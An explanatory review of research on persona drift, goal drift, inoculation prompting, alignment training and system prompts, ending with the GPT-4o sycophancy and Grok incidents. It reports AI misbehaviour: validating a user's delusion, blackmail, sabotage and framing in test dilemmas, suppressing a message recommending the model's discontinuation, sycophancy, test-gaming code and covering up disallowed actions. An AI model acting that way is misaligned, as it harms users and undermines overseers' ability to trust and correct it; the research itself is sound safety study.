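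Capping cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new ones. The jailbreaks assigned a harmful character immediately, so this reduction does not measure protection against gradual drift.

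The evidence on capping and gradual drift comes from a few conversations that the researchers replayed with the same user messages. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it hedged its statements about consciousness and did not reinforce the belief. In another, Llama encouraged a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, whereas the capped model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. These examples show that capping can help in serious cases, but not how often it does.

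### Drift in real coding sessions

Coding hardly moved the models along the Assistant Axis, but those conversations were short. For *ContextEcho* (2026), Ding, Yu and colleagues collected 57 long sessions from people using the agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, mostly for software work. In a method called snapshot-then-probe, they copied the context at some point in a session, asked the model an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session.

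A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaimed personal preferences scored 3, and one that named a favourite without hedging scored 0. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. The filler was meaningless text with the same length and number of turns as the real session. A positive gap means the real session made the model less guarded.

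The researchers gave one session, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, to 23 models from ten organisations. Seventeen had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the models tested at all 12 points in the session, gaps ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B. Claude had written the replies in this session, so most models were continuing another model's work. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far they would drift in sessions containing their own replies.

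A small gap can also mean that a model was unguarded to begin with. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but it scored only 0.88 after the filler, so its score had little room to fall. Ding and colleagues describe it as an unexplained exception among the Claude models. Llama 3.3 70B is a clearer case of stability, scoring 2.62 after the filler and 2.65 after the real session.

A separate test used all 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5. The average gap was only 0.165, and the averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, so it isn't clear that this model drifted at all. The open model Qwen3-32B had a gap of 0.469, which was positive in every session. In a September 2026 extension to newer models, the gaps were 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

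Where drift occurred, it often came early. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost none after five steps but reached 0.68 by step 25. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards. Compaction, in which an agent replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary to save space, did not reset the gap; the average change over 169 compactions was −0.03.

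Ding and colleagues also shuffled the real sessions or replaced them with unrelated ones, and the shift was about the same size. So the general character of the text seems to matter more than the history of a particular session. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that even unrelated conversations can make a model more agreeable.

Despite the drift, models still identified themselves as AI, and their answers to simple factual questions did not change. The clearest practical problem was in following format rules. When asked for one shell command with no introduction, the four older Claude models broke the rule more often after the real session than after the filler. However, when the agents continued the same coding task, the real session improved their tool calls, probably because it contained the relevant file names and errors.

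The guarded manner measured here is not the same as a position on the Assistant Axis. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end at one layer, its answers became slightly less guarded rather than more guarded.

### Reminders, placebos and corrections

An exchange of about 78 tokens, inserted near the end of the context, restored the guarded manner. In it, the user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or continuity between sessions, then asks in a second message for bare shell commands and gives an example. A scripted assistant reply follows each message. The researchers compared this exchange with others that had the same structure but covered unrelated matters, such as converting kilometres to metres. These are the average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 on ten sessions.

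| Text added to the session | Score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Unrelated exchange (three versions) | 1.90–2.16 |
| Reminder and demonstration | 2.91 |
| The same instructions stated twice, without a demonstration | 2.99 |

The unrelated exchanges produced between a quarter and a half of the improvement, so part of the effect is a generic reset. The rest depends on the reminder's wording, which the test favours because the reminder states that the model has no aesthetic preferences and the judge rewards answers that disclaim them. The result therefore shows that models follow the reminder, but not that a general character has returned.

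For this purpose, the plain instruction worked as well as the combined exchange. The instruction appeared twice, once immediately before the question, which probably helped. In four Claude models, a reminder in a recent user message also worked better than one in the system prompt, by 0.15 to 0.43 points. On four strict format tasks, the share of correct outputs rose from 82.1% to 90.2% with the combined exchange and to 89.4% with an unrelated exchange, so nearly all of the gain on those tasks came from the generic reset.

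The strongest case for instructions comes from *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026). In 1,200 conversations, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about a school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four judge models used only those messages to rate 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 54.

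The experimenters tried three kinds of correction. In the first, they reminded the model to remember its persona and continue in a way that reflected it. In the second, they reinjected the whole persona description. In the third, a monitor model wrote tailored instructions. It read the persona, the last four messages and a table comparing each symptom's current rating with its first, then wrote two to four sentences on what to change, such as letting restlessness show in the current situation. The reminders and reinjections came either at three fixed points or whenever the total rating had moved by more than about four points. The tailored instructions came only when the total had moved that much.

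| Correction | First score | Last score | Slowing of the later decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Reminder, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder, after a shift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, after a shift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction written for the lapse | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages describe the rate of decline after the second rating, when the corrections could first take effect. The scores had already fallen by then. Over the whole conversation, the total fell by 7.7 points with the tailored instruction and by 19.9 points without any correction, a 61% smaller drop. Every kind of instruction still helped, and timing the corrections by monitoring was no better overall than using a fixed schedule.

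Besides being better worded, the tailored instruction added new measurements of the conversation to the context, and a second model interpreted them. Leins and colleagues did not test these parts separately. The monitor also received ratings on the same scale that measured success, so the instruction may have led the model to mention the rated symptoms without making the character more convincing. The target was the first rating, so the method would have preserved an inaccurate initial portrayal just as it would an accurate one.

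Some of the decline may not be drift in the usual sense. A student who has already described losing homework and daydreaming in class may talk about something else next. The judges saw only the latest messages, so they would record fewer symptoms. Under either explanation, asking for particular symptoms should raise the score.

### A persona that loses its system prompt

The models in ContextEcho kept calling themselves AI assistants, but an agent can also lose an assigned identity while the conversation still contains plenty of information about it. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) studied Paul, a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through Discord. The agent received regular automated "heartbeat" messages asking it to check for new tasks. After a series of these, it answered a greeting by referring to Paul as someone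 else and denied that it could reach the user on Discord.

A software fault caused the failure. The software included the persona when it started a session but left it out whenever the session resumed, although the conversation history remained intact. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had displaced the persona, but 46 attempts, including a replay of the original conversation, did not reproduce the failure as long as the persona was in the system prompt.

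This fault allowed a clean comparison between sessions that had the persona in the system prompt on every turn and sessions that had it only on the first. Each session received between 1 and 15 heartbeats before a message from a person. None of the 20 sessions with the persona on every turn failed. Of the 40 sessions with it only on the first turn, 37 showed at least one failure, such as treating Paul as a third party. All ten of those that received a single heartbeat failed, and more heartbeats did not make failure more common.

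The agent sometimes kept the persona after losing the system prompt. In 20 sessions where it had just had a conversation with a person that often referred to Paul's character, it showed no visible dissociation on the next turn. The heartbeats were automated and also differed from that conversation in content, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered. Restoring the persona to the system prompt reversed the dissociation in all ten sessions that tested it, and in another five the agent changed back within a single conversation.

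The change could go unnoticed in ordinary conversation. When the user contradicted an affected agent, it resumed normal conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions. In a larger follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul. The others presented themselves as Claude, and some added that Paul was just the bot's name. When the persona had stayed in the system prompt, 17 of 17 answered as Paul. These counts come from a coding that was revised after the coders disagreed, but the original coding gave nearly the same contrast, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

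The result comes from one model in one software system, but it shows how much the position of a persona can matter. The model could use facts about Paul from the conversation without speaking as Paul. Developers can prevent this failure by resending the persona on every turn, and at least one affected agent system now does so by default.

### Goals under pressure

Researchers can measure drift more objectively in agents with an explicit goal, because the agents' actions show whether they still pursue it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in a *Technical Report* on goal drift, had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies they invested in, and every purchase had to favour one goal over the other. Over 30 trading quarters, the agents then received news articles and emails that pressured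 them towards the opposite goal but contained no order to switch. The drift score, from 0 to 1, measures how much less of its budget an agent invested in line with its goal than the same model did without this pressure.

When the prompt only stated the goal of maximising profits, the final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A stronger prompt nearly eliminated the drift. It called profit the agents' "one and only goal" and instructed them to use the whole budget to pursue it and to ignore emissions. A similar prompt worked for the emissions goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o benefited more from the stronger wording than the two smaller models.

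The strong prompt did not keep most of the agents from drifting when their goal changed partway through. In a second experiment, the system prompt told them to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then return to their main goal of cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to that goal almost perfectly, even when the first phase lasted 64 quarters. The other three models drifted more the longer the first phase lasted, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Much of the drift consisted of failing to act, since agents were more likely to keep old high-emission shares than to buy new ones.

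Arike and colleagues suggest that the first test was easier because an agent that starts out pursuing its goal fills its context with examples of doing so, and can continue by repeating them. After a change of goal, they suggest, the same tendency works against the instruction.

### Drift inherited from another agent

If a model's resistance to drift depends partly on its own good record, replacing that record should weaken the resistance. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) tested this with newer models in the same trading simulation. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. Each model was then given the history of a GPT-4o-mini agent that had drifted under the same pressure, and continued from there for ten more quarters.

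Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally invested further against the goal in the system prompt. The versions of Gemini and Sonnet that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. When the inherited history contained a 32-quarter first phase and a missed change of goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten quarters.

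This study scored each agent on its whole portfolio, including any bad investments inherited from its predecessor. Many models put new money into the right shares but did not sell the inherited ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt required agents to use the whole budget. Telling GPT-5-mini explicitly that the budget included existing holdings made it consistent, where a vaguer prompt had not. The explicit wording made little difference to most other models, so unclear instructions explain only some of the failures.

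Obeying the system prompt in a direct conflict with the user is a poor predictor of resisting inherited drift. To test whether models inherit drift because they give too little priority to the system prompt, the experimenters put the profit goal there and an instruction to cut emissions in the first user message, with no further pressure. The two GPT models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B came next, although it was among the models most prone to inherited drift. The Gemini models and the standard Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user, yet they had resisted drift better than Qwen in several of the other tests. This test differs from inherited drift because an inherited history contains no competing instruction, only a record of someone acting on another goal.

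The results were different in a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told agents to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. After inheriting a drifted history, most models returned to the assigned goal, and only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task is the most likely reason, since sorting a queue leaves less doubt about what to do than managing a portfolio. A queue also has no equivalent of old shares that an agent must decide to sell. The models' own values might have played a part, though a preference for treating the sickest would have made it harder to return to the assigned goal. The experiment had only five runs per condition, so it does not settle the question.

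### Fading instructions or contrary evidence?

A model might drift because an instruction loses influence as text accumulates after it, as the attention decay measured by Li and colleagues suggests. Or it might drift because the context fills with evidence for another persona or goal, as in the Bayesian model of accumulating examples. In the first case, repeating the instruction should be enough. In the second, a developer may also need to remove or relabel the earlier text.

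A fading system prompt cannot explain the drift along the Assistant Axis, because the drifting models had no system prompt. Length alone does not explain the drift in coding sessions either, since the real sessions made models less guarded than filler of the same length did. The combined reminder kept Claude Sonnet 5 near the maximum score even 100 assistant messages later. The corrections to the simulated student seemed to wear off much sooner, but the experimenters removed each one from the context after a single reply.

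Arike and colleagues tested distance more directly by replacing the first phase of the trading simulation with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was generally much lower than after the real first phase, and it grew only slightly with the message's length. This test may underestimate fading, because attention decays between turns and one long message removes nearly all of them. In another version, they kept the user messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that the agents were copying a pattern. Arike and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense also cannot buy shares, so it gets a high drift score without adopting another goal.

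Old books weakened Lowet and Kurzeja's safety instruction even though the books contained no examples of unsafe behaviour, so some fading seems to occur. However, their model was small, and Paul's persona in the system prompt lasted 15 heartbeats without a failure.

Both explanations have difficulty with the early onset in coding sessions, since one agent step leaves little time for an instruction to fade or for evidence to accumulate. The Bayesian model can account for it if the first example provides most of the evidence. A few lines may be enough for a language model to infer that it is in a working session with a colleague, and thousands of further steps would then add little. This would also explain why shuffled and unrelated sessions had the same effect.

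Who wrote the text can also affect drift. In the same model, sessions from Claude Code caused about twice as much drift as sessions from Codex CLI, although the two sets also differed in other ways. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), pairs of models debated for 20 turns and influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

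Goal drift grew with the length of the earlier phase, so it fits the idea of accumulating evidence better than the change in manner does. But evidence can also come from only a few examples. The model's position on the Assistant Axis closely followed the latest message, and once Paul's persona was no longer in the system prompt, a single heartbeat ended it.

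## Framing the training data instead of instructing the deployed model

Reminders, filters and edits to activations all act on a trained model while it runs. Developers can also change the text used in fine-tuning, the further training on examples that adapts a model to a purpose. That text affects how the model behaves later, even when it isn't in the prompt.

### A prompt that exists only during training

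Fine-tuning data often teach more than a developer wants. If an assistant in the examples always praises users for correct answers, the model may learn to confirm wrong answers too. Inoculation prompting is a method for learning one trait from such data without the other:

1. The developer identifies an unwanted trait in the training examples.
2. They add an instruction that requests this trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish", and leave the replies unchanged.
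3. They fine-tune the model on the modified examples.
4. They leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

The resulting model shows the trait much less than a model trained on the same replies without the instruction.

Two research groups published the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with half the solutions in Spanish and half in French. On ordinary chat prompts, the model replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish training examples, the model never replied in Spanish and reliably used French. Inoculating the French examples instead had the opposite effect.

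The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad behaviour spreads to unrelated situations. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was added to the training examples in three datasets, the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, but it spread much less. One of the datasets contained only harmless but unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

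In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to sycophancy. They trained the small model Gemma 2B on 1,000 examples in which a user correctly works out the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant praises and confirms the answer. After ordinary training, the model also confirmed wrong answers. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training examples reduced this but slightly lowered accuracy on the same kind of problem.

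They compared this with a more conventional approach, training on the unmodified examples and then warning the finished model that the user might be wrong. The best of seven warnings reduced sycophancy only slightly. An instruction can therefore be effective when included in training even where instructing the finished model has little effect, although the two instructions here also had opposite content.

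The wording of an inoculation prompt greatly affects how well it works. "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well than "Behave as if…". Instructions to praise the user during training made the trained model praise users less, but it still agreed with their wrong answers.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues found a larger effect in Qwen2.5-7B (*Shifting the Gradient*, 2026). After ordinary training on sycophantic replies, the model scored 94.1 out of 100 for sycophancy. When trained with a single inoculation prompt, it scored 5.6 on average across nine different prompts.

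### Explaining away

The leading explanation is that the prompt "explains away" the trait. In probability theory, an observation becomes weaker evidence for one cause when another cause already accounts for it. Wet grass suggests rain, but much less so if the sprinkler was on. Likewise, a Spanish reply to an English question suggests that the assistant speaks Spanish by habit, unless the prompt asked for Spanish. If the prompt already makes the reply likely, training should change the model's general tendency less.

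Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, express this as a difference in log-probabilities. Let π₀ be the model's probabilities before training, x the user's message, y a reply, and P a prompt that requests the unwanted trait u. The prompt explains the trait away if

log π₀(y | x, P) − log π₀(y | x) ≈ λ · log c(x, y)

The left side measures how much more probable the prompt makes the reply. On the right, c is a score for how strongly the reply expresses u, and λ is a constant. In preference training, the ideal solution raises the log-probability of each reply in proportion to its reward. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of parts, one for each trait, which assumes the traits are independent. If the prompt already supplies the part for u, training only has to supply the others.

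Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model flatters users in 2% of its replies by default and 80% when a prompt requests flattery, and that 90% of the training replies contain flattery. Without the prompt, training has to raise the log-probability of flattery by log 0.90 − log 0.02 = 3.81. The prompt supplies log 0.80 − log 0.02 = 3.69 of this, which leaves 0.12. If the model learned only this remainder and applied it with or without the prompt, it would flatter users in 2.25% of its replies after the developer removed the prompt, instead of 90%.

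Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea by rewriting 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B to teach it traits such as overconfidence and conflict avoidance. Inoculation substantially reduced these traits during preference training, in which the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The two 2025 papers had studied only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies.

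If the explanation is right, the prompts that elicit a trait most strongly before training should also suppress it best afterwards. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between elicitation and suppression in four of five cases. In the fifth, they trained a base model on code that passes the visible test but fails on other inputs. None of the prompts made the model write such code before this training, but they still reduced it afterwards. The prompts may have made such code more probable without making it common enough to appear in the sampled solutions.

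A simpler explanation is that the model learns to show the trait only when the training prompt is present. If so, training with any distinctive prompt should reduce the trait when that prompt is absent. Grant and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on replies in an "evil" character. Models trained with neutral instructions kept 95% of the evil behaviour seen after ordinary training, and those trained with random sentences kept 97%. Prompts requesting the trait did lower the model's prediction error on the evil replies, as explaining away requires.

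But the simpler explanation seems partly right. Most of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared when the test system prompt differed from the training one, so the model had tied some of what it learned to the training context. Prompts requesting sycophancy also worked in some cases, though evil scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the prompt.

Tan and colleagues showed that a prompt can work through an association the model has just learned. They first trained a model to reply in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on replies in capitalised Spanish. In this second round, "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak it, but "You are Alice" was less effective than an explicit instruction at suppressing capitals.

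### Lost skills and leftover triggers

A prompt may also explain away something the developer wants the model to learn. Wichers and colleagues offer a rough formula for any trait that a judge can score:

score after training − score before = k · (score in the training data − score the prompt elicits before training)

The scores on the left are for ordinary prompts, and k measures how fully the learning carries over to them. Suppose k is 1, the model starts at 20 for both playfulness (unwanted) and empathy (wanted), and the training replies score 80 for both. A request for playful replies raises playfulness to 75, so the model learns only the remaining 5 points and ends at 25. If the request also raises empathy to 60, the model gains only 20 points of empathy and ends at 40 instead of 80.

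The experiments with GPT-4.1 mini followed this pattern. A request for playful replies stopped the model from learning empathy, because playful replies tend to be empathetic anyway. A request for brief replies barely reduced the model's playfulness.

Grant and colleagues observed the same side effect when they wrote all the evil replies in capitals and treated capitals as the wanted trait. Inoculation with three alternating prompts lowered the evil score from 91.9 to 31.5 but also cut the use of capitals from 99.4% to 54.8%. A single fixed prompt nearly eliminated the evil behaviour and blocked the capitals too. They trained the model on the text of the prompts as well as the replies, which made this side effect stronger.

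Inoculation is better at preventing a trait than at removing one. When a model that was already strongly evil was trained on more evil data, inoculation lowered its evil score by only 0.7 points compared with no defence. Preventative steering, which pushes the model's activations towards the trait during training and stops afterwards, lowered the score by 61.0 points.

The trait can also return after training. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts still brought out broad misalignment in inoculated models, including one that mentioned only the security of the code. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave on request. Anil and colleagues found a similar weakness in safety training that shifted the intercept of their power law. Harmful replies became rarer when the prompt contained few bad examples, but enough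 examples could still produce them.

Part of the problem is that uniform inoculation never shows the model how to behave when nobody requests the unwanted trait. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) therefore set aside 5% of the data, choosing examples that showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They repeated these examples to fill 25% of the training and paired them with varied prompts, including neutral ones and explicit instructions not to show the unwanted trait. All other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

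They tested this stratified method in six combinations of model and traits, one of which involved sycophancy. In all six, models trained this way showed the unwanted trait less often than models trained with ordinary inoculation when the prompt did not request it. These models also kept more of the wanted trait on average. Repeating the clean examples just as often, but with the inoculation prompt attached, helped less, so the contrast between prompts contributed to the improvement. The method depends on sorting the examples carefully. When the experimenters let tainted replies into the clean set, the unwanted trait became much more common.

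Even then, a model showed the trait when the inoculation prompt requested it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this response by replacing up to half of the tainted replies under that prompt with clean ones, but the trait declined only roughly in proportion. In another version, they trained the models to show the trait only when the inoculation prompt came with a particular password. The models showed it much less when the password was wrong or missing. A company could then control access to the trait by deleting the password from unauthorised users' requests.

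### Training on reasons, documents and stories

Inoculation requires a developer to know which trait to suppress, but developers also want models to behave well in situations nobody has anticipated. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training data for this purpose at Anthropic. Their tests placed Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

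They first used training scenarios that closely resembled the tests, with replies in which the assistant always declined to misbehave. For a second version, they generated the replies with an extra system prompt that encouraged the model to reason openly about its ethical obligations, then deleted this prompt before training. In a third dataset, the user, not the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave advice. Claude then rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions in Claude Sonnet 4 after each kind of training.

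| Added training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with ethical reasoning, about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

Training on the advice data matched the best result from training on test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. Its effect also carried over better to other situations. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Training on test-like scenarios reduced misalignment on the tests themselves but not on separate audits like this one.

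Without the final rewrite, the advice data barely helped, so the difference probably comes more from the quality of the reasoning than from whether the user or the assistant faces the dilemma. A fairer comparison would apply the same rewrite to the test-like scenarios.

In an appendix, Kutasov and colleagues reversed inoculation by placing a prompt that encouraged ruthlessness before well-behaved replies during training, and this reduced misalignment further. The log-probability difference explains the result. A ruthless prompt makes a good reply less likely, so training shifts the model more strongly towards good behaviour, and some of that extra shift remains after the developer removes the prompt.

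They also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, before general chat training. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think these texts work by changing what the model expects of an AI character. They suggest that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in such stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had another name. This resembles moving away from the default character along the Assistant Axis, though they did not measure that movement. Even after the training, models described Claude's beliefs and their own differently, which suggests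 that they had not fully adopted the character.

Anthropic's experience since then has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), a researcher there, wrote seven months later in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general judgement does not contradict the earlier experiments, since several of the many datasets Kutasov and colleagues tried also generalised badly. Their successes also come mostly from two older models and a few fictional tests, whereas Lindsey also considers incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Developers still find it hard to predict which training data will carry over, and Lindsey writes that safety work increasingly needs interpretability for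 this kind of prediction, among other purposes.

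## What system prompts can and cannot do for alignment

Most companies that build services on a language model can't retrain it, so they rely on a system prompt to constrain its behavior. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of such instructions with that of the situation a model is placed in.

### Instructions and circumstances compared

In the study, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions a model takes on its own that violate norms or people's intentions. They built 11 simulated settings, mostly workplaces. In one, a model picks out important Slack messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the model. The researchers varied 12 features of these settings independently and ran 628,653 trials with 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google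 and Meta.

Six of the features, called strategic, affect what a goal-driven agent would gain or risk by misbehaving. Examples are a threat to replace the model, human review of its actions, and a conflict between its goal and the company's. The six non-strategic features include the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and an instruction about misalignment. One version of this instruction encouraged the model not to feel constrained by norms. Another read, "Do not take actions you believe Marcus would not want you to take." The most detailed version prohibited deception, sabotage and several other behaviors.

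The statistical model is a Bayesian logistic regression, in which each feature F adds its own amount to the log-odds:

log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is the baseline for a particular model in a particular setting, and each c is the effect of one feature. Four features had the largest effects: a goal for the model, a conflict between that goal and people's aims, the instruction about misalignment, and an instruction to act independently or to consult people. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, puts the effects of the goal and the conflict at a factor of roughly 1.5. Dividing the odds by 1.5 lowers a 50% rate to 40% and an 89% rate to 84%.

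To compare the two groups of features, the researchers measured how much the fit improved with the strategic features alone (A), the non-strategic ones alone (B) and all twelve (C):

strategic share = (A − B + C) / 2C

This is the average of the strategic features' contributions when they enter the model first and when they enter last, as a share of the total. It was slightly more than half overall, and between 30% and 70% for most models.

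The split between strategic and non-strategic features doesn't show whether instructions or circumstances matter more. The goal counts as strategic even though the system prompt states it, and the date counts as non-strategic even though it is a circumstance. Three of the four most influential features are text in the system prompt, and only the goal conflict comes from the surroundings, so among the features tested, instructions mattered at least as much as circumstances. But this comparison leaves out the baseline b, which varied by much more than a factor of 1.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of trials in one version of an email scenario and in none of 1,448 trials in another.

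The design may also make the instructions look more effective than they are. The researchers revised the settings until some misbehaviour appeared, and 85% of trials used neutral or permissive wording. A setting that produces misbehaviour partly by chance under those wordings will tend to produce less under any other. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge this bias but consider it minor.

Another check favours the instructions. When the researchers excluded four settings where the misbehaviour was debatable, the effects of goals and goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models, while most other effects barely changed. In one of those settings, the newest Claude models had often just asked for clarification before sending an email.

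### What researchers claim about system prompts

*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 and sorted their claims about system prompts and similar standing instructions. The table gives the number of claims for and against some of the purposes.

| Purpose | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a model to a subject or context | 172 | 6 |
| Modifying its behaviour | 148 | 11 |
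| Aligning it with people's values and goals | 29 | 19 |
| Ranking instructions by source | 45 | 42 |
| Having effects that transfer to other models or settings | 39 | 65 |
| Having stable effects | 12 | 72 |
| Withstanding jailbreaks | 7 | 62 |

These are counts of claims, some of which only state what a prompt is meant to do, so they don't measure the strength of the evidence. Most of the papers also predate the models that follow system prompts best. Still, the pattern is plausible. Researchers broadly agree that a system prompt changes what a model does, but mostly doubt that the change will hold in a long conversation, under a different wording or after a switch of model. The change can be very large, as in a study quoted by Neumann and colleagues, where prompts for or against a misaligned behaviour moved its rate to nearly 100% or nearly 0% in the setting tested.

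The doubts matter because governments have begun to treat system prompts as evidence of how a model behaves. Under a US executive order of July 2025, companies that sell language models to federal agencies may disclose the system prompt to help show that a model is ideologically neutral. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give evaluators the prompt. Neither scheme requires a record of later changes to the prompt. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control" if regulators read the prompt without testing how the model behaves.

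### GPT-4o's flattery

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that the text of a prompt may reveal little about how a model will behave. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI finished releasing the update to ChatGPT users on 25 April, and that the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

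OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, 27 April, and on Monday began restoring the older model, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025) compared the two prompts and found that the old one told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first attributed the model's sycophancy to the old prompt. The company later confirmed that the "vibe" line was not the cause, and observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. So the sycophancy rose after the training changed, while that line apparently stayed the same.

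OpenAI says the new prompt mitigated much of the harm, but it gives no measurements, and the prompt was in use for only a day or two before the older model replaced the faulty one. The company's tests had missed the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, the users who tried the update seemed to like it, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, OpenAI promised changes to both training and system prompts.

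### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update on 7 July had brought back outdated instructions on how Grok should interpret users' posts, and the update stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and identified three lines that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

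In xAI's account, these lines made Grok prioritize earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, over its own values. The posts contained the extremism, and the instructions led Grok to match it. The regression in the propensity study would miss this combined effect because it adds up each feature's effect separately. The posts can't explain everything, though, since Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

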